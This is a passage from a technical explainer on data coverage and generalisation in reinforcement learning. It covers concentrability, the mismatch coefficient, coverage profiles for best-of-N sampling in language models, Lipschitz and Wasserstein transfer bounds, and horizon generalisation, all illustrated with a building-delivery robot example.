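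Relabelling changes only the goal attached to each recorded step. The recorded situations and actions stay the same, so relabelling cannot add a lift ride that no robot ever took. It can also misrepresent an unpredictable environment. If the lift sometimes skips the plant room's floor, the runs relabelled with that goal are the ones where it stopped there, so they make the lift look more reliable than it is.

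### Concentrability for one policy or for all

The concentrability coefficient is the largest ratio between a policy's occupancy and the data distribution. Zhu and Zhang (2023), in *Provably Efficient Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, define it with the goal included. For a policy π, C^π is the smallest number such that

d^π(s, a, g) ≤ C^π · μ(s, a, g) for every situation, action and goal.

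Single-policy concentrability requires C^π to be finite for one good policy, while all-policy concentrability requires the same finite bound on C^π to hold for every policy, including bad ones. Older methods needed the all-policy version because they estimate values for whatever policies arise during learning, and an error anywhere those policies go can make the next policy worse.

The difference is large in practice. Suppose the building has 10,000 places where the robot could be. Whatever data we choose, the shares add up to 1, so some place has a share of at most 1/10,000. A policy that drives there and parks may spend 90% of its time there, which makes its coefficient at least 9,000. But a good policy might pass through 40 places on its way to a given room, and recordings of fairly competent runs could keep its coefficient below 10.

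A learner that relies on the single-policy version may overestimate the value of a corridor missing from the data and choose it for that reason. Methods that rely on this version therefore favour behaviour that resembles the data, which is called pessimism.

### A guarantee for learning from recordings

Zhu and Zhang prove such a result for offline goal-conditioned learning, in which the agent learns from recordings and makes no new attempts. Their algorithm, VP-learning, modifies an earlier method called GoFAR. It looks for a policy that maximises

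expected reward − α · (chi-square divergence between the policy's occupancy and the data).

The number α sets the strength of the pessimism. The algorithm solves the problem in two separate steps.

1. It fits a value function V(s; g), which estimates the future reward from each situation. For every recorded step it then computes r + γ · V(s′; g) − V(s; g) + α, where r is the reward, γ the discount factor and s′ the next situation. Apart from the added α, this number measures how much better the step turned out than expected.
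2. It trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions, weighting each by that number and ignoring actions for which it is negative.

If the environment is unpredictable, the algorithm first fits a model of what happens after each action. The objective squares the estimated value of the next situation, so using one recorded outcome in place of the average would bias the result.

The proof requires single-policy concentrability for the policy that is best under the penalised objective. That policy and its value function must belong to the sets of functions that the algorithm searches. Every candidate policy must also give each action at least some small probability τ. With N recorded steps and α chosen to suit, the regret is then at most proportional to

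C / N^(1/12),

where C is the concentrability coefficient and the constant depends on τ, the range of values and the size of the function sets.

This rate is so slow that halving the bound takes 2¹², or 4,096, times as many recorded steps. The best known rate, 1/√N, would take four times as many, but the earlier method that achieves it makes stronger assumptions about the function sets, requires knowing how the recorded robot chose its actions, and solves a less stable optimisation problem.

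The theorem also assumes that the goals in the data and the goals in use both come from p, so the goal factor is 1. If the goals in use come from q, the density-ratio bound multiplies the result by W. In the plant-room example, the bound grows by a factor of 20 because of the missing lift rides and by a further factor of 5 because of the change in requests.

Zhu and Zhang tested different values of α on five simulated robot tasks. GoFAR corresponds to α = 1, which in theory can leave a constant regret however much data there is. The best values were between 0.05 and 0.5. On the object-picking task, the return was 20.7 with α = 0.2 and 18.2 with α = 1. On the other four tasks, the gains over α = 1 were no larger than the variation between the three random seeds. These tests did not involve a change of goals.

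### Why a broad starting distribution helps

An agent that learns by trial and error collects its own data, so its coverage depends on where it goes. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy in whichever direction raises its average return. They get little information about situations that the current policy rarely visits.

*Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) describes a chain of 50 states. In each state, two actions lead away from the goal and one leads towards it. An agent that starts at the far end and picks actions at random needs more than 10¹⁵ steps on average to reach the goal. Until it does, every sensible estimate of the gradient is zero.

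Their remedy is to start training runs from a broader distribution ν instead of always starting where the agent starts in use. The argument uses the advantage A_π(s, a), which is how much better it is to take action a in s and then follow π than to follow π from the outset. Adding up the changes in π's value along the path of the best policy gives the performance-difference lemma:

regret of π = [1/(1−γ)] · (average of A_π(s, a) over the best policy's occupancy).

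Training, however, can only detect advantages in the situations that π itself visits. Suppose that from starts drawn from ν, choosing the best action in every visited situation has an average advantage of at most ε. Write d* for the best policy's occupancy from the real starting point and d_π for the occupancy of π from ν. Then

regret ≤ [ε/(1−γ)] · max d*(s)/d_π(s) ≤ [ε/(1−γ)²] · max d*(s)/ν(s).

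The first inequality has the same proof as the density-ratio bound, which works because the best action's advantage is never negative. The second holds because π spends at least a fraction 1−γ of its discounted time in its starting situation. The mismatch coefficient is the largest value of d*(s)/ν(s).

If every training run starts at the charging dock, the coefficient is infinite, because the best policy visits places where no run starts. If runs start evenly across all situations, the coefficient is at most the number of situations, since d*(s) cannot exceed 1. In the chain, that bound is 50, and one run in 50 starts right next to the goal, so the agent can learn the last step first and work backwards.

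Training can also make coverage worse. In a two-state example, Kakade and Langford show that improving the policy in one state cut visits to the other from 20% of steps to as few as one in ten million. Progress then stalled for a very long time, because the better rewards depended on learning in the rarely visited state.

Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, relate the mismatch coefficient to training time. For a basic policy-gradient method with a separate parameter for each state and action, the bound on the number of updates grows with the square of the coefficient. They also prove that the number of updates must depend on the coefficient to some extent for any method that uses only the ordinary gradient, even if the gradient is exact. Natural policy gradient, which rescales each update according to its effect on the policy, avoids this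 dependence in this setting. But when the policy class is too limited to fit the values exactly, the coefficient multiplies the approximation error. The mismatch coefficient is never larger than the all-policy concentrability coefficient, since it involves only the best policy.

In training, a run's starting state includes its goal. A robot at the dock with a request for Room 12 starts in the state (dock, Room 12), so p is part of the starting distribution and the mismatch coefficient includes the factor q(g)/p(g). Setting rare goals more often and starting runs in unusual places both broaden the starting distribution.

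Broadening the starting distribution can reduce performance from the real starting point if the policy is too simple to do well everywhere. Kakade and Langford suggest keeping some weight on the real starting distribution and using prior knowledge of which states a good policy visits.

### The coverage profile and best-of-N sampling

Language models are usually pre-trained to predict text, then trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses to prompts. The prompt corresponds to the goal and the response to the behaviour. Reinforcement learning needs behaviour coverage because it can only reward responses that the model sometimes produces.

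Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure this with the coverage profile. Let π_ref be a reference distribution of good responses and π₀ the model. For a number N,

Cov_N = probability that π_ref(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ≥ N,

where x is a random prompt and y is a response drawn from the reference. It is the share of reference responses that the model makes at least N times too rare, so lower is better.

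Suppose each prompt has one right answer, which the reference always gives. The model gives it with probability 1/5 on 70% of prompts, 1/50 on 20% and 1/10,000 on the remaining 10%. Then Cov_10 is 30% and Cov_100 is 10%. A single response is right 14% of the time. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest grade. With N = 100 it succeeds on 87% of prompts, and most of the failures are on the 10% of prompts included in Cov_100.

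Chen and colleagues show that a good profile is enough for best-of-N to work. If Cov_M is at most 1/2 and N is at least 2M · log(1/δ), then best-of-N scores at most Cov_M + δ below the reference. For a single prompt, we can set aside the reference responses to which the model gives at most 1/M of their reference probability, which lowers the score by at most Cov_M. The model gives every other response more than 1/M of its reference probability, and these responses make up at least half of the reference distribution. We can therefore accept or reject each draw at random so that accepted draws follow the remaining reference distribution and each draw has at least a 1/(2M) chance of acceptance. The chance that all N draws are rejected is at most e^(−N/(2M)), which is at most δ. Otherwise, best-of-N does at least as well as an accepted draw. In the example, with M = 100 and δ = 1%, 922 draws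 guarantee a success rate of at least 89%.

A good profile is also necessary in the worst case. For any model and any N, there is a way of grading under which best-of-N falls short of the reference by at least half of Cov_2N. One such grading gives a 1 only to responses that are at least 2N times less likely under the model than under the reference. Each draw then has at most 1/(2N) of the reference's chance of success, so N draws have at most half of it. The shortfall may be smaller on a real task, for example because the task accepts many different answers. Chen and colleagues also note that the minimal conditions for reinforcement learning, as opposed to best-of-N, are still unclear.

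Ratios between distributions multiply here as well. If the training text contains a right answer 10% of the time and Cov_(N/10) relative to that text is 1%, the error on the task is about 10%. The analysis assumes the same mix of prompts in both stages. If the mix changes, the density-ratio bound also applies to the coverage profile, so the target profile is at most W times the training profile.

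### Why cross-entropy can be a poor guide

Pre-training minimises cross-entropy, which penalises a model for giving low probability to the text it should predict. Apart from a constant that depends only on the text, cross-entropy equals the average of log(π_ref/π₀), known as the KL divergence. The coverage profile instead measures how often this logarithm exceeds log N. A few extreme cases can make the average very large, and the average can fall even as more cases exceed log N.

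Suppose a response occurs on average once in 1,000 examples and the training set has 500. There is a 61% chance that the response never appears in the training set. If it doesn't, a model fitted to the observed frequencies gives it probability zero, and this one rare response makes the KL divergence infinite, while Cov_N is only 0.1%.

Chen and colleagues prove that pre-training can produce good coverage even when the KL divergence is large. If a model gives a training response 1/N of its true probability, that response lowers the model's log-likelihood by log N compared with the true distribution. They assume that the set of models under consideration includes the true distribution, so a model that does this often cannot have the highest likelihood.

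The theory was tested on small transformers that had to find paths through layered graphs. In one experiment, the graphs had 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers, and 5% of them used a path-choosing rule too hard for the model to learn. The final KL divergence grew in proportion to path length, while the coverage profile did not depend on it. This would be expected if the model guesses at each fork on the hard graphs, because longer paths make it less likely to produce the correct path but do not change the share of graphs that are hard.

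In another experiment, coverage eventually got worse while cross-entropy kept improving. Each graph had four valid paths, and the right one followed one rule in 90% of graphs and the opposite rule in the other 10%. The model could not tell the two kinds of graph apart. The KL divergence fell throughout fine-tuning, but coverage was best midway, when the model did about equally well on both kinds. After that, the model lost coverage of the rarer kind. For large N, the coverage profile predicted best-of-N success better than the KL divergence did.

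An idealised calculation shows why. Suppose the model cannot tell the graphs apart and only chooses how often to follow each rule.

| How often it follows the common and the rare rule | KL divergence | One attempt | Best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.69 | 50% | 99.6% |
| 90% and 10% | 0.33 | 82% | 95.7% |

Matching the 90/10 mix minimises cross-entropy and improves the first attempt, but it makes eight attempts less likely to include a success.

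### Coverage at the start of reinforcement learning

Experiments in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) support the link between a behaviour's starting probability and later learning. Models that initially had a negligible chance of producing a target behaviour failed to learn it when they were rewarded only for the complete behaviour.

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) analyses this mathematically for a simplified language model. If the starting model gives the right response with probability α, the number of graded attempts needed is proportional to 1/α. When the model is barely better than guessing, that number can be exponential in the length of the response. Grading each step separately makes it linear in the length. For the archive's six-digit code, a robot that learns only whether the door opened may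 need up to a million attempts. If a light confirms each correct digit, 60 key presses are enough.

The coverage profile is usually impossible to measure, because nobody knows the reference probabilities. Researchers instead use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. In *TailSFT*, Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026) tried to improve pass@k during supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model imitates example answers. Their method repeatedly drops the examples on which the model has improved most and trains on the rest. With the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-3, pass@16 rose in 15 of 18 combinations of training data and benchmark. They then applied the same reinforcement learning to pairs of models, one fine-tuned this way and one in the standard way. In all five comparisons, the model fine-tuned with the new method ended with a single-attempt success rate 1.2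 to 3.9 percentage points higher. In the three coding comparisons, that model's rate had been the lower of the two before reinforcement learning.

*Beyond Validation Loss* (Sun, Simchowitz and Song, 2026) reports a similar pattern in simulated robots that learned from demonstrations. During training, pass@k for large k peaked and then declined while average success was still rising. The robots became more reliable from starting positions they already handled and lost their occasional successes from harder ones. For example, suppose success rises from 60% to 90% from an easy position and falls from 10% to 0% from a hard one. Average success then rises from 35% to 45%, but average pass@32 falls from 98% to 50%.

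Sun and colleagues also compared an earlier and a final version of the same policy. The two had similar average success, but the earlier one had higher pass@k. For each version, they generated new attempts, added the successful ones to the demonstrations and trained a new policy. On a threading task, the new policy succeeded on 37% of runs when the attempts came from the earlier version and on 32% when they came from the final one. On a task of putting away a mug, the figures were 56% and 50%. But high pass@k did not always make up for low average success. When they compared much earlier, less reliable versions, which one did best after reinforcement learning could depend on the task and on the amount of further training.

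## Smoothness across neighbouring goals

The bounds based on overlap guarantee nothing about Room 73 if it is never a training goal. A designer may still expect the robot to succeed there, because it almost always reaches Room 72 next door. To turn that expectation into a guarantee, the designer needs a measure of distance between goals and a limit on how fast performance can change with distance.

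### The Lipschitz bound

Let dist(g, g′) be the distance between two goals, for example the number of metres between two doors. A policy's value is Lipschitz with constant L if

|V(π, g) − V(π, g′)| ≤ L · dist(g, g′)

for every pair of goals. If L is 0.5 percentage points per metre, the robot's success rates in two rooms 4 metres apart differ by at most 2 points.

The bound also needs a distance between whole distributions. We can turn p into q by moving probability from some goals to others, and the Wasserstein distance D(p, q) is the least average distance over which it has to move. Ren and colleagues prove that

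J_q(π) ≥ J_p(π) − L · D(p, q).

To prove this, we treat any plan for moving the probability as a way of drawing a training goal g and a target goal g′ together, with g following p and g′ following q. For each pair, V(π, g′) ≥ V(π, g) − L · dist(g, g′). Averaging over pairs gives J_q ≥ J_p minus L times the plan's average distance. This holds for every plan, including the one with the smallest average distance.

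Suppose all 100 rooms lie along one corridor with their doors 4 metres apart. Training uses only the even-numbered rooms, and people ask only for the odd-numbered ones, all equally often. The largest density ratio is infinite and the total-variation distance is 1, so neither bound is informative. But moving every training goal by one door produces the target distribution, so the Wasserstein distance is 4 metres. With L as above, the robot's success rate falls by at most 2 points.

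Ren and colleagues use the same proof but let the starting situation vary too. Their distance is the distance between the goals plus c times the distance between the starting situations, where c is a chosen weight.

### Why the regret bound has 2L

Regret is V*(g) − V(π, g), and both terms can change between neighbouring goals. From one room to the next, the best achievable value can rise by L times the distance while the policy's value falls by the same amount. Regret can therefore change by up to 2L times the distance, and

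Σ q(g) · Reg(π, g) ≤ Σ p(g) · Reg(π, g) + 2L · D(p, q).

The best achievable value V*(g) varies smoothly with the goal g if the score of each fixed behaviour does. If grading any fixed behaviour on g′ instead of g changes its score by at most L · dist(g, g′), then the best behaviour for g scores at least V*(g) − L · dist(g, g′) on g′, so V*(g′) is at least that large. The same argument with g and g′ swapped shows that V*(g) and V*(g′) differ by at most L · dist(g, g′).

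The policy's own value needs further conditions to be smooth, because the policy takes the goal as an input and can act differently when the goal changes. Suppose the designer encodes the robot's goals as room numbers, and the network responds sensibly only to the even numbers it saw in training. The robot then reaches every even-numbered room and no odd-numbered one, although a perfect robot would reach them all. This can happen whatever the building's layout. Encoding goals as map coordinates makes it more likely that the network treats neighbouring rooms alike, but doesn't guarantee it.

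If a perfect robot can reach every room every time, V* is constant and L alone is enough.

### Choosing intermediate goals

Ren and colleagues used their bound to choose training goals. In their setting, the designer can sample the target goals, but these goals are so hard that an untrained agent almost never reaches one. The bound's right-hand side, J_p(π) − L · D(p, q), is large when the policy does well on the training goals and those goals are close to the target goals. Their method, hindsight goal generation, therefore alternates between improving the policy and choosing training goals that make this quantity large.

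1. Draw a batch of target tasks, each with a starting situation and a goal.
2. For every target task and every recorded attempt, find the situation reached in that attempt with the lowest value of (distance to the target goal) − (policy's value for reaching that situation)/L. Add c times the distance between the two starting situations.
3. Match each target task to a different attempt so that the total cost is as low as possible. Using different attempts prevents all the new goals from coming from a single run.
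4. Set the selected situations as goals, let the agent attempt them from the target tasks' starting situations, and train on the results with hindsight relabelling.

The constant L determines how ambitious the goals are. Suppose the robot has reached one spot 40 metres from the target, where it succeeds on 90% of runs, and another 10 metres away, where it succeeds on 20%. The method picks the spot with the lower cost, which is the distance to the target minus the success rate divided by L. If L is 1 percentage point per metre, the costs are 40 − 90 = −50 and 10 − 20 = −10, so the method picks the easier spot. If L is 5 points per metre, the costs are 40 − 18 = 22 and 10 − 4 = 6, so it picks the closer one. Ren and colleagues did not know L, so they tuned it. On a box-pushing task, the method worked reasonably well as long as L was not too small.

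They tested the method on eight simulated tasks with a robot arm or hand, most of them modified so that the goals lay far from the starting positions. It clearly beat ordinary hindsight relabelling on four tasks and did about as well on the other four, which were either too easy or too hard to separate the methods. On the box-pushing task, the generated goals gradually moved towards the target area, while ordinary relabelled goals stayed near the box's starting position for many rounds. The method also beat relabelling combined with goals of intermediate difficulty, even when an idealised sampler supplied those goals.

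These results show that smoothness is useful for choosing the order in which an agent should practise goals. They provide less evidence about performance on goals far from all training goals, because the training goals moved towards the target as the agent improved.

### Covering every task within a radius

The Wasserstein bound requires some knowledge of q. A simpler version does without it by requiring every possible target task to be near some training task. Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if every target task lies within distance r of a training task, then

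regret on any target task ≤ ε_max + 2L · r,

where ε_max is the largest regret on any training task and r is the covering radius. They assume that every policy's return is Lipschitz across tasks.

The proof compares the trained policy and the target task's best policy on the nearest training task. Moving from the target task to that training task lowers the best policy's performance by at most L · r. On that training task, the trained policy performs at most ε_max worse than any other policy. Moving back to the target task lowers the trained policy's performance by at most another L · r.

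This bound holds for every target distribution on those tasks, but it replaces the average training regret with the worst, which can be 100% even when the average is 1%. Covering the space can also take many tasks. In a corridor 100 metres long, 10 training goals are enough for every point to be within 5 metres of a goal. A floor 100 metres square needs 100 goals, and a space with five such coordinates needs 100,000, if distance is the largest difference in any coordinate.

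A designer who knows roughly what people will ask for can combine smoothness with the density-ratio bound. Replace each target goal with its nearest training goal, and call the resulting distribution q′. If W′ is the largest ratio of q′ to p, then

target regret ≤ W′ · (average training regret) + 2L · r.

Suppose training covers the 50 even-numbered rooms equally, with a failure rate of 0.1%, and every request is for Room 73. Replacing Room 73 with Room 72 gives a density ratio of 50, so the first term is 50 × 0.1% = 5%. A perfect robot reaches every room, so we can use L instead of 2L, and the 4 metres between the two doors add 2 percentage points. The robot therefore fails at most 7% of the time.

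Hidaoui and colleagues tested how well teams of agents trained only on recordings performed on new tasks. The tasks differed in features such as layout and number of agents, so the environment changed as well as the goal. The tasks came from four simulations: a robot warehouse, a foraging game, a wiring puzzle in which agents must not block one another, and a simplified StarCraft battle. Training on 5 to 10 tasks instead of one multiplied the average return on new tasks by 5.4 in the warehouse, 1.3 in foraging, 2.9 in the puzzle and 3.2 in the battles. With the additional training tasks, the best learning method for each simulation achieved 62% to 89% of the return of the system that produced the recordings.

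More recordings of the same warehouse tasks improved performance on those tasks, but performance on new ones levelled off. The bound could explain this, since more data can reduce ε_max but not the covering radius. With more warehouse tasks, performance on the training tasks fell while performance on new tasks mostly kept rising, which is consistent with a larger training regret and a smaller radius. Larger networks, up to 6.2 million parameters, did better on both training and new tasks.

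Hidaoui and colleagues could not compute the radius directly, so they used a substitute called proxy coverage. They described each task by two numbers, such as the number of shelves and the number of robots in a warehouse, and scaled both to lie between 0 and 1. Proxy coverage is 1 minus the distance from a new task to the nearest training task. Both proxy coverage and performance rose as they added training tasks. This is weak evidence for the bound, because adding a training task can never lower proxy coverage. The two numbers also leave out differences that may matter. For example, two warehouses with the same numbers of shelves and robots have distance 0 even if their layouts differ.

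### Walls, locks and time limits

Smoothness depends on how distance is measured. Suppose Rooms 14 and 41 share a wall 20 centimetres thick, but the robot has to drive 60 metres to get from one to the other. If it reaches Room 14 in time and never reaches Room 41, its value falls from 1 to 0 over 0.2 metres, so L is at least 5 per metre. The bound then allows values to differ by 20 between rooms 4 metres apart, even though they can only range from 0 to 1. With driving distance, this pair requires an L of only 1/60 per metre, which allows a difference of about 0.07 over 4 metres.

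Ren and colleagues tried a similar change in the box-pushing task. They put a fixed wall in the way and compared straight-line distance with the length of the shortest grid path around it. The agent learned the task in significantly fewer attempts with the path length.

Travel time does not solve the problem of a locked door. Suppose a storeroom next to Room 72 has a keypad. A robot that knows the code gets from Room 72 to the storeroom in ten seconds, while one that doesn't never gets in. If distance means an expert's travel time, the storeroom is close and the smoothness assumption is false. If it means this robot's own travel time, the storeroom is infinitely far away and the bound gives no information about it. The designer would also have to test the robot on the door to learn that distance. Hidaoui and colleagues warn that smoothness can fail when the structure changes abruptly from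 one task to the next.

If the Lipschitz condition fails for a share δ of the pairs in the plan that moves p to q, the lower bound on J_q falls by at most a further δ · H, because the value can drop by at most H on each of those pairs. For example, if 2% of requests are for locked rooms, they lower the guaranteed success rate by at most 2 percentage points.

A pass/fail threshold can make regret jump even when the robot's behaviour changes gradually. Suppose a run counts only if the robot arrives within 60 seconds, and the robot always takes 2 seconds longer than the best possible time. Its regret is zero for a room that a perfect robot reaches in 57 seconds, but at its maximum for one that takes a perfect robot 59. Regret returns to zero at 61 seconds, because a perfect robot fails too.

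Random variation in travel time makes the success rate change gradually around the threshold. If arrival times follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 seconds, the success rate changes by at most about 4 points per second of average travel time. Rooms with average times of 59 and 61 seconds then have success rates of 54% and 46%. A graded reward can also help. Ren and colleagues penalised the agent for every step before it reached the goal, so arriving two steps late adds about two steps' penalty.

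Hidaoui and colleagues propose a distance between tasks for which smoothness can be proved. When two tasks share an environment, this distance is the largest difference between their rewards for any situation and action. For pass/fail goals, though, it is usually 1 for every pair, because arriving at Room 72 gives a reward of 1 under one goal and 0 under the other, however close the two goal rooms are. The provable L is then 1/(1−γ), which is also the largest possible regret, so the bound is uninformative.

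A designer can always choose a distance that makes L small. Setting dist(g, g′) = |V(π, g) − V(π, g′)| makes L equal to 1 for any policy, but computing this distance requires the policy's value on the target goals, which is what the designer wants to predict. Estimating L from the training goals alone can give a value that is too low. If the robot does almost equally well in Rooms 72 and 74, the estimate is small, but Room 73 between them may be locked. The designer therefore needs a map or other outside knowledge to justify the distance. Ren and colleagues leave learning a good distance to future work.

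### Ball-mass ratios and the transfer exponent

The bounds so far limit how much worse a finished policy can be on the target. Statisticians have also studied how fast a learner's target error falls as it collects more graded training examples, when the right answers vary smoothly. Their results apply to separate predictions, such as how much battery charge a trip will use, not to sequences of decisions.

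A smooth relation lets a learner use examples near a target goal, so what matters is how many training examples fall in its neighbourhood. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, compare the probabilities of balls, where the ball B(x, r) contains every goal within distance r of x. The pair (p, q) has transfer exponent κ if, for some constant C > 0,

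p(B(x, r)) ≥ C · q(B(x, r)) · (r/Δ)^κ

for essentially every target goal x and every radius r up to Δ, the largest distance between any two goals. A smaller κ means better coverage.

For example, suppose training goals are spread evenly over a floor 100 metres square, and all the target goals lie on a straight line across it. A line has no area, so a training goal falls on it with probability zero, and the density ratio is undefined. But a square 10 metres wide, centred on the line, contains 10% of the target goals and 1% of the training goals, a ratio of 10. For a square 1 metre wide, the ratio is 100. The ratio is proportional to 1/r, so κ is 1.

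| Training and target goals | Density ratio | Transfer exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio has an upper limit | Finite | 0 |
| Target uniform on [−1, 1], training density proportional to \|x\|^κ | Infinite at 0 | κ |
| Training on a floor, target on a line across it | Undefined | 1 |
| Training on a line, target on the whole floor | Undefined | Infinite |
| Training on even-numbered rooms, target on odd-numbered ones | Infinite | Infinite |

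The last row shows how this differs from the Wasserstein bound, under which a loss of up to L times the gap between rooms can remain however much data is collected. With a finite transfer exponent, the error can shrink towards the best possible as data accumulate, which requires training examples that get arbitrarily close to every target goal.

Kpotufe and Martinet analyse a classifier that takes a vote among the nearest examples. For a Lipschitz relation in d dimensions, with no special assumption about how often the answer is close to a toss-up, its excess error after n training examples is roughly

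n^(−1/(2 + d + κ)).

The exponent κ thus has the same effect as κ extra dimensions. When the learner also has target examples, n training examples are about as useful as n^((2+d)/(2+d+κ)) target examples. In the floor example, d is 1 because the target is a line, so 10,000 training examples are about as useful as 1,000 target examples, ignoring constant factors. Kpotufe and Martinet prove that no method can improve on these rates in the worst case, even one given p and q exactly, so exact importance weights would not improve them.

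In *Ensembles of Random Partition-Based Models under Covariate Shift*, Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly (2026) study models that divide the space into random cells and average the training examples in each. Under severe shift, the cells of a single model can contain too few examples. Averaging enough such models restores the best possible rate in the cases they analyse, and more severe shifts can require larger ensembles.

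Like the largest density ratio, the transfer exponent depends on the worst target goal. In *Transfer Learning under Covariate Shift*, Zamolodtchikov and Hang (2024) point out that the exponent is infinite when goals can lie arbitrarily far out and distant goals are more common in the target than in training. It is therefore infinite in the earlier example of two normal distributions with variances of 1 and 0.9, although the density ratio's second moment is finite. Ma and colleagues note that the two kinds of condition cannot be compared directly.

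### The transfer function

Averaging over target goals avoids this dependence on the worst one. Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, defines the transfer function

T(a) = average over target goals of p(g)^(−a),

where p(g) is now the training density. It is large when many target goals lie where training is thin. The integrability index a* is the point above which T(a) is infinite.

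This function comes out of a simple calculation. To predict the answer at g, average the answers of its k nearest training examples. There are about n · p(g) · r^d examples within distance r, so the k nearest lie within about (k/(n · p(g)))^(1/d). For a Lipschitz relation, the squared error from using neighbours instead of g itself is at most proportional to the square of this distance, and the error from noise is about 1/k. The best k balances the two and gives a squared error of about

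(n · p(g))^(−ρ_d), with ρ_d = 2/(2 + d).

Averaging over target goals gives n^(−ρ_d) · T(ρ_d). If T(ρ_d) is infinite, we can use the fact that the error is bounded, so that a smaller power a also gives a valid limit. The main result for learning from training examples alone is that, with high probability,

squared error ≤ constant · T(a) · (log n / n)^a

for any a that is below a* and no larger than ρ_d. Thin coverage has no effect on the exponent while a* is above ρ_d, and slows learning when it is below.

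Suppose the designer wants to predict the battery charge needed for trips along a single corridor. Trip lengths follow exponential distributions, with an average of 10 metres in training and 30 metres in use. About 1% of training trips but 22% of target trips are longer than 46 metres. The training density at 46 metres is a hundredth of its value at the dock, so n has to be 100 times as large to give the same accuracy at 46 metres as at the dock. With the same n, the squared error at 46 metres is about 22 times as large as at the dock.

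In this example the density ratio is unbounded and its second moment is infinite, but T(a) is finite for every a below 10/30, so a* is 1/3. Without the shift, the squared error would fall as n^(−2/3), and cutting it to a tenth would take about 32 times as many trips. With the shift, it falls as n^(−1/3), and the same cut takes 1,000 times as many. If the target trips averaged less than 15 metres, a* would be above 2/3 and the shift would not change the exponent.

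The method has to use fewer neighbours where training examples are sparse. With a fixed number, Zamolodtchikov and Hang's guarantee has exponent a*/(a* + 1), or 1/4 here, so the same improvement takes 10,000 times as many trips instead of 1,000.

A few target examples can largely make up for thin coverage. With n training trips and m target trips, the error at g depends on n · p(g) + m · q(g), so accuracy is determined by the training trips near the dock and by the target trips further out. Zamolodtchikov's rates give the following squared errors for the battery example, with constants set to 1 and logarithmic factors left out.

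| Graded trips | Squared error |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 from training | 0.01 |
| 10,000 from the target | 0.002 |
| Both | 0.001 |

Reaching 0.001 with training trips alone would take a billion of them, and with target trips alone about 32,000.

The theory assumes that the probability of every small ball is roughly its volume times the density at its centre. This holds for exponential distributions, but not for normal distributions or for densities that fall to zero at a point as a power of the distance from it. *Nearest-neighbour matching on unbounded supports and covariate shift transfer* (Viel, 2026) uses a related condition that also covers normal distributions.

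Viel's problem is easier because it only requires estimating an average over the target, such as J_q, not the right answer for every goal. The method gives each logged request the grade of the nearest training run and averages these grades. If grades vary smoothly with goals that have at most two coordinates, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/n + 1/m, where n is the number of graded runs and m the number of requests. In many cases this holds as long as the target's tail is less than twice as heavy as the training distribution's. In the corridor example, this condition would allow trips in use to average just under 20 metres, but not 30.

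## Goals made of parts

A smoothness guarantee for a room requires a trained room nearby. But a goal far from every trained goal may still consist of familiar parts. Suppose the robot has only practised trips of up to 10 metres, and its goal is now at the far end of a 400-metre corridor. If it can make every short trip along the way and heads for the right intermediate points, it will arrive. Goals can also combine several requirements, such as "reach Room B without entering Room A". In both cases the designer has to cover the parts, and there may be far fewer parts than whole goals. With 100 rooms along a corridor, there are 9,900 ordered pairs of a starting room and a different goal room, but in only 198 of them are the two rooms neighbours.

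### Planning invariance

Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, ask when an agent trained on nearby goals will also reach distant ones. Their answer involves a planner, which takes the current situation s and the goal g and returns a waypoint w between them. A policy is planning invariant if it acts the same way whether its stated goal is g or w:

π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w), where w = PLAN(s, g).

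For example, a robot at the dock takes the same first step when sent to Room 73 as when sent to Room 36, which is halfway there. Breaking the trip into stages would not help such a robot.

A policy has horizon generalisation if it is optimal at every distance whenever it is optimal for all situations and goals less than some distance c apart. The distance d(s, g) from situation s to goal g can be the smallest number of steps between them. This distance obeys the triangle inequality, d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g), because a trip via w cannot be shorter than the shortest trip. A quasimetric is a distance that obeys this inequality but can differ between the two directions, for example because of a one-way door.

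Myers and colleagues prove that a policy can be planning invariant if it always picks the action that leaves the shortest remaining distance. If w lies on a shortest path to g, an action that starts a shortest path to w also starts one to g, so the policy can choose the same action for both.

### How the reachable distance doubles

The proof of horizon generalisation is an induction. In the corridor it goes as follows.

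1. Training makes the policy optimal for every start and goal less than 10 metres apart.
2. Take a goal less than 20 metres away. The midpoint of the shortest path is less than 10 metres away, so the policy's action for the midpoint is optimal.
3. By planning invariance, the policy takes the same action for the goal, and this action starts a shortest path there.
4. The robot is now closer to the goal, and the same argument applies to its next action. The policy is therefore optimal for all goals less than 20 metres away.
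5. Repeating the argument extends this to 40 metres, then 80, and so on.

Six doublings take the robot from 10 metres to 640, which is more than the length of the corridor.

This version of the proof assumes a deterministic environment, where each action has one possible outcome. To handle random outcomes, Myers and colleagues replace waypoints and goals with probability distributions and measure the distance between them with a one-directional version of the Wasserstein distance.

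A policy that is optimal for nearby goals can still fail on more distant ones. Myers and colleagues construct a policy that is optimal for goals up to H steps away but takes a wrong first step towards a goal H + 1 steps away. To generalise to more distant goals, the policy must also follow a distance that obeys the triangle inequality.

The short-range skill has to be perfect everywhere. If the robot cannot get through one doorway, the induction fails for every goal beyond it. Training runs that all start at the dock don't establish this skill, because the second leg of a long trip starts somewhere else. The starting situation also includes anything else that affects the robot, such as its battery charge. If every practice run starts with a full battery, the robot has not practised short trips on a low one, but its battery may be low by the fortieth leg of a long trip.

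### Tests of horizon generalisation

Myers and colleagues first tested the idea on a small navigation task. They estimated travel times between places from short recordings, then made the estimates obey the triangle inequality by repeatedly replacing d(s, g) with the smallest d(s, w) + d(w, g) over places w. A policy that followed the corrected distances had almost perfect horizon generalisation.

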